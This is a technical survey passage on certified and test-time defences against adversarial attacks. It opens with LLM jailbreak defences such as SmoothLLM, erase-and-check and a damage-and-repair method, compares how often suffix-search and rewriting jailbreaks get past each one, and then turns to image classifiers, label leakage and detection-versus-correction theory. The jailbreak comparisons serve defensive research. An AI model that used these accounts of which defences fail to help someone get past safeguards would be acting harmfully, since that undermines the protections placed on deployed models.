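In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker can change only a limited number of tokens. They measure the model's votes across copies of the prompt, each of which keeps a random few of the user's tokens and hides the rest. The attack can affect only copies that keep at least one changed token, because the others are the same with or without it.

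If each copy keeps 5 of 20 tokens, a single changed token appears in a quarter of the copies. A refusal with 90% of the votes on the clean prompt then keeps at least 65%. Two changed tokens can affect 45% of the copies, and the refusal could lose its majority, so the certified radius is one token. Cheng and colleagues' printed condition gives a radius of six because it requires the refusal's share only to exceed the share of affected copies, when it should exceed that share by more than 50 percentage points. Their reported radii may therefore be too large. They also report that the defence, with a model trained on incomplete prompts, cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. This reduction was measured in experiments, so it doesn't depend on the condition.

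### Repairing the damaged prompt

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM, much as Salman and colleagues put a denoiser before an image classifier. After damaging each copy of the prompt, the defence rewrites it as normal text, for instance by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising, so that the model's input is closer to its training data.

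Their guarantee again starts from α. By Hoeffding's inequality, the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ)/2N).

The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact binomial sum gives a much stronger guarantee. For ten copies with α = 0.8, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a success probability of at least 0.83, while the exact value is 0.994. The paper also assumes that α grows at least in proportion to the share of characters changed, and that the repair step makes it grow faster. The proof does not rule out a rewrite that preserves the attack's meaning, so the evidence for the repair step is experimental.

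The table gives their results for Vicuna. The last column is the share of harmless instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Defence | Suffix search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Adaptive rewriting attack succeeds | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 19.3% |
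| Damage and repair | 0% | 20% | 22% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check blocked the most attacks, although its certificate does not cover the rewriting attack. It also halved the share of instructions followed, a far greater loss than its 97% acceptance rate for safe prompts suggests. Those prompts, which Kumar and colleagues generated with ChatGPT, may have been easier to recognise as safe. SmoothLLM lost about as much usefulness and blocked fewer attacks. The suffix search succeeded against it 8.6% of the time, well above the rate of under 1% that Robey and colleagues reported, perhaps because the settings differed.

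The repair step preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness. The version in the table uses a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. Lin and colleagues trained this network partly on jailbreaks, which may give it an advantage against similar attacks. When the rewriting method was chosen at random instead, the adaptive attack succeeded 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues adapted only the rewriting attack, arguing that the suffix search needs gradients that their defence does not provide. They did not try a differentiable stand-in like the one Robey and colleagues had built.

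## Moving the input towards each class

The repair step in the last defence turns each damaged prompt into a single cleaned-up version. Another kind of defence, for images, makes one altered version of the input for every class and uses the sizes of the changes to choose the class. For example, turning an attacked picture of a cat into a convincing cat should take a much smaller change than turning it into a convincing horse.

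Blau, Ganz and colleagues named this defence TETRA in *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (2023) and renamed it CODIP in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025). The later paper adds datasets and attacks but uses essentially the same algorithm and repeats the CIFAR-10 figures. The 2023 paper has no theorem, even in its appendices, and the 2025 paper has none in its main text. Both make a clear assumption, though, and there is a short proof for an idealised version of the defence.

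### How the defence measures the change

Let z be the received input. For each class i, the defence looks for a change u that makes

L(F(z + u), i) + γ‖u‖²

as small as possible. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is near zero when F is confident that its input belongs to class i. The second term penalises large changes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The defence starts from u = 0 and takes 30 gradient steps, all scaled to the same length α, while keeping the pixels in their valid range. It then returns the class with the smallest ‖u‖, measured in ℓ2. With ten classes, this takes 300 gradient computations per image. On ImageNet, the defence tries only the 20 classes that F considers likeliest.

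The method needs no generator because it relies on a property of adversarially trained networks called perceptually aligned gradients. In such a network, following the gradient towards a class adds visible features of that class to the picture. In one of TETRA's examples, when a picture of a lorikeet is moved towards the class "toucan", a faint toucan appears on the bird's wing.

### The ideal version

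If each change moved z exactly to the nearest true member of the target class, the defence would choose the class nearest to z. That choice is always right when the classes are more than 2ε apart.

For example, let the clean inputs be 0 for class A and 2 for class B, and let F switch from A to B at 0.5 instead of at the midpoint, 1. If an attacker moves 0 to 0.6, F classifies it as B. The nearest member of class A is 0.6 away and the nearest member of class B is 1.4 away, so the ideal defence outputs A. The defence moves the boundary from 0.5 to 1, so its output is correct whenever an attack moves a clean input by less than 1.

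As in exact projection, the distance must use the same norm as the attack. Suppose class A contains (0, 0, 0, 0), class B contains (0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The classes are 0.25 apart in ℓ∞, more than twice the budget. But the attacker can change the first input to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is 0.2 from A and 0.15 from B in ℓ2, so comparing ℓ2 distances picks B. CODIP uses ℓ2 distances even against ℓ∞ attacks. TETRA's appendix also covers ℓ1 and a measure of perceptual difference, but not ℓ∞.

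*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) comes closer to the ideal. For each class, it searches the images that a generator can produce for the best match to the input. It calls the resulting classifier robust by construction, because those images cannot come arbitrarily close to an adversarial example. A proof would also have to show that the closest match comes from the right class.

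The condition for projecting onto a generator's outputs also applies here. The answer is right if ε + τ is less than half the class separation, where τ is the generator's largest error, now measured within each class. For a separation of 1 and ε = 0.3, τ must be less than 0.2. If the search within the right class can also miss the best match by up to 0.1, τ must be less than 0.15. An attacker could therefore succeed by making that one search fail.

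### Where the proof breaks

**The gradients come from an imperfect classifier.** CODIP moves towards inputs that F confidently classifies as the target class, which may not actually belong to it. If F is already fully confident of class B at 0.6, moving towards B hardly changes the input, and the defence repeats F's mistake. This fits the results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy under attack TETRA raised from 0% to only about 1%.

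With a two-class linear classifier F, the defence cannot correct any mistakes, even if it finds the exact minimum. The loss pulls the input towards each class in proportion to the probability that F gives the other class. If F gives "dog" 60%, the loss pulls the input more strongly towards "cat", so the change towards "cat" is larger and the defence predicts "dog", as F did. Any benefit must come from the curvature of a non-linear network's outputs.

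**A penalty replaces exact projection.** The change u stops growing where the penalty balances the reduction in loss, which may be well short of the class. If the loss falls at a constant rate g, this happens at ‖u‖ = g/(2γ). For example, let γ = 300, with one class 0.6 away and another 1.4 away. If the loss falls at a rate of 120 towards the nearer class and 60 towards the more distant one, the changes are 0.2 and 0.1. The defence picks the class with the smaller change, which here is the more distant one.

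**The steps have a fixed length and number.** Unless clipping shortens them, steps of constant length α cannot converge, because each one starts or ends at least α/2 from the minimum. For a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, TETRA uses α = 1.5, three times the attack budget. Blau and colleagues use α to control the balance between accuracy on clean and attacked images, whereas in the ideal version α would not affect the answer.

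### Measured gains

The table shows CODIP's results under AutoAttack. All the base classifiers are adversarially trained, and the first column lists the attacks used to train them.

| Data, network and training attack | Test attack | Clean accuracy, without → with CODIP | Accuracy under attack, without → with CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.33% → 85.00% | 60.77% → 66.86% |
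| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1.0 | 87.33% → 85.00% | 35.01% → 53.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.83% → 87.40% | 29.04% → 51.66% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 62.40% → 55.18% | 32.06% → 37.61% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2 3.0 | ℓ2 3.0 | 57.90% → 51.51% | 30.85% → 45.75% |

On CIFAR-10, the gains are largest against attacks that the network was not trained on. In the first row, CODIP's lead is small because another test-time defence, DRQ, reached 66.23%. Classifying an image with CODIP took about 126 times as long as running the network once.

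These attacks targeted only the base classifier, and the defence then processed the finished images. Blau and colleagues call attacking this kind of defence directly "computationally impossible". An appendix covers a white-box attack, but the headline gains come from the attacks on the base classifier, so they measure how well CODIP undoes attacks made for a different system. Accuracy under an adaptive attack could be much lower.

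TETRA includes one attack that targets part of the defence. On large datasets, the defence considers only the k most likely classes, so an attacker can try to push the true class off this list. For ImageNet with k = 20, this attack removed the true class from the list for about 2.5% more of the images than an ordinary gradient attack. The attack did not target the comparison of distances.

Such an attack should not require differentiating through all 30 steps. At the exact minimum, the gradient of the objective's value with respect to z is −2γu, where u is the change the defence has found. The attacker could run the defence once, move z along the change for a wrong class and against the change for the true class, and repeat. Each step would take about as much computation as one run of the defence. The attack might need refining, because CODIP compares the lengths of the changes and does not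 reach the exact minimum.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) cites a 2022 review by Croce and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke existing test-time defences. The paper also reports that most of these defences take 8 to 500 times as much computation as running the classifier once. The review predates TETRA and CODIP, so it does not show how robust they are. Kulkarni and Weng's own defence, which switches off some of a network's internal units, improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average under adaptive attacks they designed for it.

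### Attacks that give away the label

An attack on the base classifier alone can help a defence classify the image correctly. Most such attacks raise the loss of the true label, so the perturbation points away from the true class. A defence that reverses the perturbation therefore moves the image towards that class.

Suppose F labels an image correctly when its score is above zero, but the clean image scores −0.2 and is misclassified. An attack lowers the score by 0.5, to −0.7. If the defence detects this shift and moves the score back by 1.5 times as much, the score rises by 0.75 to 0.05, and F labels the image correctly. Without the attack, the defence would have nothing to reverse, and the image would stay misclassified.

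*ATAC* (2025) proposed this explanation when its defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, scored higher under attack than on clean images. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) called the effect label leakage and tested for it in two other CLIP defences, AOM and Defend-CLIP. Both defences average the internal features of noisy copies of the image, then move the original image's features towards and past this average.

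The undefended model classified 66.5% of clean images correctly across 12 datasets. With strong correction, the defended model's accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. At the effect's peak, the defended model correctly classified about two-thirds of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified. When Malik and colleagues applied the same correction to those images without attacking them, almost none were classified correctly. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, leakage added 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the budget.

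Malik and colleagues recommend attacking only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly. This prevents a defence from getting credit for images that model misclassified, but the attack can still reveal the labels of the images it changes. Under this rule, AOM still scored 55.86% at 1/255, compared with 50.60% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so AOM's accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed 50.60%.

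Their own defence, ReACT-CLIP, has a similar problem. Its accuracy rose from 58.47% at an attack budget of 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255. They attribute the lower figure to weak attacks being harder to detect. But an attacker with the larger budget could also use the weaker attacks, so the figure for 4/255 overstates worst-case accuracy. None of these attacks was designed to take the defence into account.

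CODIP never scores higher under attack than on clean images in its main tables, so it does not show this clear sign of leakage. But its steps towards the true class use the same network's gradients to lower the same loss that the attack raised, so they may retrace the attack. In the last row of the table, CODIP recovered 55% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Against three ImageNet attacks generated using other networks, it recovered only 7% to 17%. The budgets and networks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

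### A correction that exists but has to be found

Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, do offer a theorem, for a defence that rotates, shifts or rescales the image. It is meant to show that some such transformation, f, corrects an attacked image. For a clean image x, an attacked version x′ and one layer h of the classifier, it gives the bound

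‖h(f(x′)) − h(x)‖₁ ≤ LS‖x‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞,

where L depends on the layer's weights and S is the size of the image. Li and colleagues conclude that a corrective transformation exists when the right-hand side is small enough.

The first term does not shrink as the attack gets smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, the brightest equal to 1, it is 1,024L even if the attacker changes nothing. The bound also covers the output of only one layer, so it guarantees the label only if the rest of the network gives the same label despite a difference of that size. If L is at least the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the layer's filter, a transformation that leaves the attacked image unchanged satisfies the bound for any small attack, even though it corrects nothing.

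To support the theorem, Li and colleagues applied up to 1,000 random transformations to each CIFAR-10 image, stopping as soon as the classifier predicted the correct label. With enough attempts, accuracy was high on both clean and attacked images. But the stopping rule uses the true label, which a defender does not have. Under the same rule, a classifier that guessed at random among ten classes would reach 99.997% accuracy within 100 attempts. With a single random transformation, accuracy was only 36.98% on clean images and 23.39% under a ten-step gradient attack.

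Li and colleagues trained a network on attacked images to predict which transformation to use when the label is unknown. Its accuracy was 90.41% on clean images and higher under five of the six attacks that perturb the pixels, reaching 92.34% under a one-step gradient attack. Label leakage could explain the higher accuracy, because the attacks used the true labels and the network learned from images attacked in similar ways. Accuracy was 85.59% and 86.94% under two attacks that bend the image, a kind of attack the network had not trained on.

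## Conditions that no transformation can do without

Whether any transformation can correct attacked inputs depends partly on the data. A defended classifier F(T(x)) is itself a classifier, so every limit that applies to all classifiers applies to it. One such limit depends on class separation, and another on how much of the input space the data fill.

### Robust classes fill little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, consider inputs with n values, scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1, and attacks of ℓ2 length up to ε. They call a classifier f (ε, δ)-robust if at most a fraction δ of inputs have a misclassified point within ε. They call a class concentrated if at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set of volume at most

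C·e^(−nε).

Their theorem states that if an (ε, δ)-robust classifier f exists, at least one class is concentrated, with C equal to the volume of the region f assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, all of them are concentrated, with δ replaced by Kδ and C equal to the volume of the largest region f assigns to any class.

The proof has three steps:

1. The overall error under attack is an average over classes, so some class has an error of at most δ. Let A be the region where f gives that class's label.
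2. An input of this class withstands every attack only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. The inputs that satisfy this form the core of A, which must therefore hold at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of such sums, then implies that the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A, which is at most e^(−nε) times that volume.

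If A were the whole ball and ε were 0.1, the core would be a ball of radius 0.9. It would fill 81% of A in two dimensions, but only a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

This requirement is weaker than it looks. The proof also assumes that clean inputs lie at least ε from the surface of the unit ball, so that no attack can move them outside it. Data spread evenly through the smaller ball of radius 1 − ε already satisfy the bound if C is the volume of the unit ball. The theorem tightens this limit only when f's regions are smaller than the unit ball. With ten equally common classes, the largest region fills at least a tenth of the ball, so the theorem lowers the volume limit by at most a factor of ten.

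The boundary between classes restricts the data more. Suppose the classifier f splits the unit ball in half with a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the ball's volume lie within 0.1 of that boundary. At ε = 0.1, f can be robust only if nearly all the data lie in the remaining volume.

Earlier impossibility theorems rely on the same geometry. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proves that an attacker can change the label of almost every input of some class on a high-dimensional sphere, provided that the class's probability density is nowhere too high. Pal and colleagues construct data for which this theorem does not guarantee successful attacks. The inputs of class A lie at distances between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point on the sphere, with every distance equally likely, while class B is spread evenly over the rest. The density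 of class A has no upper limit near the fixed point, which violates the theorem's condition. If a classifier switches labels at distance 0.1, attacks of size 0.01 succeed on a tenth of class A and, in high dimensions, on almost none of class B. If the classes are equally common, the classifier's accuracy under attack is about 95%.

### The converse

Small volume alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class k to have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, with at most a fraction γ of the class lying within 2ε of any other class's set. A classifier can then give label k to every point within ε of Sₖ that is not within ε of another class's set, and its error under attack is at most δ + γ. If δ is 1% and γ is 2%, its accuracy under attack is at least 97%.

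This is class separation with some exceptions allowed. The proof never uses the volume of the sets and does not provide a way to find them. A transformation can make a robust classifier easier to find, but it acts after the attack, so it cannot change how close together the clean inputs were.

### Certificates for data near several subspaces

Pal and colleagues also build a classifier for data in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional subspace, an assumption they share with Thaker and colleagues. It tries to write an input x as a weighted sum of training examples plus a small remainder. To choose the label, it multiplies x by a constant λ and finds the closest vector d for which

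|sᵢ·d| ≤ 1 for every training example sᵢ.

An example is active when |sᵢ·d| equals 1, and the classifier returns the most common label among the active examples. All inputs that activate the same examples with the same signs form a region with flat sides, and they all receive the same label.

Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, and λ = 2. The permitted vectors d form a square from −1 to 1 in each direction. Multiplying the input (0.9, 0.1) by λ gives (1.8, 0.2), and the closest point of the square is (1, 0.2). Only the class A example is active, so the answer is A. The same holds for every input whose first value is at least 0.5 and whose second is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. This region includes (5, 0.4), which is more than 4 away from the original input. The point (0.9, 0.5) is only 0.4 away but lies outside the region, because it activates both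 examples.

The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and it holds for any set of training examples. The assumption about subspaces matters for accuracy because it makes the active examples likely to come from the right class.

Pal and colleagues compared these regions with randomized smoothing on MNIST images scaled to ℓ2 length 1. They attacked a smoothed network but kept each attacked image inside the region their own method certified. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the rate of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. Its accuracy under the attacks fell below 10% at about 0.4, where their classifier could still recover the class of many images. The test favours their method, since it used only attacks their certificate covers. They also found attacks within the smoothing radius that changed their classifier's answer, so neither certificate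 contains the other. Smoothing their classifier gives it an ordinary ℓ2 certificate as well.

The method assumes clean training examples that lie exactly on the subspaces, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not have this structure.

### Random changes that the classifier learns to ignore

A random transformation T cannot protect a classifier F that is invariant to it, meaning that F(T(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw of T. The defended classifier gives the same answers as F alone, so every attack on F still works. But if F is not invariant, some draws change its answers on clean images too, and designers usually train F on transformed images to prevent this.

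*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) proves in a simple setting that this training removes the apparent benefit of the defence. Each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes, which follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. F returns the sign of its input. T adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the data by 1 on average. Retraining moves F's boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for this shift. The table applies the paper's formulas with σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

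| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random T, F unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random T, F retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random T, F retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which leaves out inputs the classifier gets wrong before the attack. By this measure the defence helps at first, but less as F becomes more invariant. A vote over many draws averages out the noise and leaves the original F. Their theorem states that robustness in this sense strictly falls as invariance rises. Overall accuracy under attack is never higher than without the defence. The untrained version looks robust only because it gets many inputs wrong before the attack, and these are not counted.

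The experiments used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and a vote over 500 draws. They tested BaRT, a defence that combines several randomly chosen transformations, with up to six at a time. Training the network on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The pattern was similar but weaker with Gaussian noise. With σ of 0.3 or more, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label almost never succeeded before this training but succeeded much more often after it.

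Gao and colleagues also found that many random defences contain too little randomness to disrupt an ordinary gradient attack. They repeated five published attacks that had averaged gradients over many random draws, but used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations achieved the same 100% success as the original 30,000. Averaging helped against stronger noise. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, with 1,000 gradient computations in each case, it raised a targeted attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%.

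### Why smoothing certificates survive

Randomized smoothing also trains F on noisy images, but this doesn't weaken its certificates, because a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The certificate doesn't show that the noise made F more robust. In the one-dimensional example, the vote agrees with the original F everywhere once retraining has undone the shift, so smoothing only proves robustness that F already had.

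A useful classifier cannot be exactly invariant to Gaussian noise. The noise can turn any image into any other, so an invariant classifier would have to give every image the same label. The attacks in these experiments could also be several times larger in ℓ2 norm than any radius that smoothing can certify at these noise levels.

Gao and colleagues note that random transformations can still hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make only a few queries.

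### Detecting an attack and correcting it

A defender who cannot correct attacked inputs might hope at least to detect them. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two goals in a protocol with three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information from training private.
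2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, with no limit on how they differ from natural ones.
3. The defender responds to the batch.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch as suspicious. In defence by mitigation, the defender also returns a new answer for each input. Let η be the permitted error rate. Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions, except with small probability:

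- **Correctness:** f is wrong on at most a fraction η of natural inputs.
- **Completeness:** the defender does not flag a batch of natural inputs.
- **Soundness:** if the defender does not flag the attacker's batch, at most a fraction η of the answers are wrong. These are f's answers for detection and the new answers for mitigation.

All parties must run in polynomial time and can learn about the data only by drawing labelled samples. The number of samples is the main resource, and training may use more samples than the attacker or the defender's final response does. The running time may grow only with the logarithm of 1/η, so the definitions suit tasks where very low error rates are achievable.

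For classification, where each input has one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector can be turned into a mitigator and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns f's answers along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with f's and flags the batch if they differ on more than a 4η fraction of the inputs or if the mitigator raised a flag.

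In a batch of 1,000 natural inputs with η = 1%, f and the mitigator will each very probably make at most 20 errors, so they differ on at most 40 inputs and the batch passes. If an attacker makes f wrong on more than 70 inputs and the batch still passes, the mitigator agrees with f on all but at most 40 of those inputs. It is therefore wrong on more than 30, which soundness makes unlikely.

The conversion takes little extra computation, but its guarantee covers only batches on which f's error rate exceeds 7η. No batch can meet this condition once η exceeds 1/7, and most of the image defences in earlier sections have error rates above 1/7 under strong attacks.

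### A task where only correction works

The comparison fails for generative tasks, where one input can have many valid answers, so two models can disagree even when both are right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Every input in this task has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input at level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. Reaching a given level requires proving that one holds that many digital signatures, which come only from samples of the data. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

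Suppose f can answer inputs up to level 100. The attacker starts with an input at level 1 and feeds each answer back into f. The levels rise through 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and after 22 calls the attacker has an input at level 106, which is too high for f to answer. The attacker encrypts this input, and the defender cannot distinguish it from a natural encrypted one. But f's answers never go above level 110, and answering an input at that level requires proof of 120 signatures. A defender who has 110 signatures from training needs ten fresh samples to respond.

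In general, if training uses K samples, mitigation needs a number of fresh samples proportional to √K, and it works against any attacker whose number of samples grows more slowly than K. Detection fails even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker can draw only a fixed number. The result depends on the security of three cryptographic tools: unforgeable signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim they prove, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The defender could also draw the extra samples during training, as long as they stay hidden from the attacker. In a later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the defender needs extra computing time instead of extra samples.

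Gluch and Goldwasser's equivalence for classification assumes an honest trainer and is about detecting bad inputs. It is therefore consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them, where the trainer is the attacker.

### Detection within a perturbation budget

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, had already shown that, for attacks of limited size, a detector robust at ε yields a classifier robust at ε/2. A detector is robust at ε if it labels the clean input x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the input. If the detector rejects an input z, the classifier searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts, and returns its label. The search can always succeed, because the detector accepts x, and x is within ε/2 of z. Any input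 the search finds is within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly.

The reverse construction builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects z if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of z. If z is within ε of x, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. The detector therefore rejects z unless the classifier also labels z correctly. The theorem is stated for any measure of distance, but this step requires a midpoint to exist, as it does for the usual norms.

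These constructions need no extra training data, but they ignore how much computation they require. Finding an accepted input near z, or proving that the label never changes near z, is generally intractable for a neural network. An efficient detector could therefore exist even where no efficient classifier does. Gluch and Goldwasser's reduction preserves running time and needs no perturbation budget, but it applies to whole batches and increases the permitted error rate.

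Tramèr uses his result to check whether published claims are plausible. If a detector had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there would also be a classifier, though possibly a very slow one, with 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. He examined 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

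The same check works for a transformation defence. If F(T(x)) has 90% accuracy under every perturbation of size up to 8/255, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 must exist. Anyone who finds such a detector implausible has reason to doubt the defence. If computation is unlimited, allowing the defence to reject inputs instead of correcting them can at most double the perturbation size it withstands at a given accuracy.

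The result of Gluch and Goldwasser suggests a test that takes less computation: compare F's labels with and without T. If T corrects attacks that fool F, the labels will differ more often on attacked inputs than on clean ones. The test misses an adaptive attack that produces the same wrong label with and without T, but T has not corrected such an attack.
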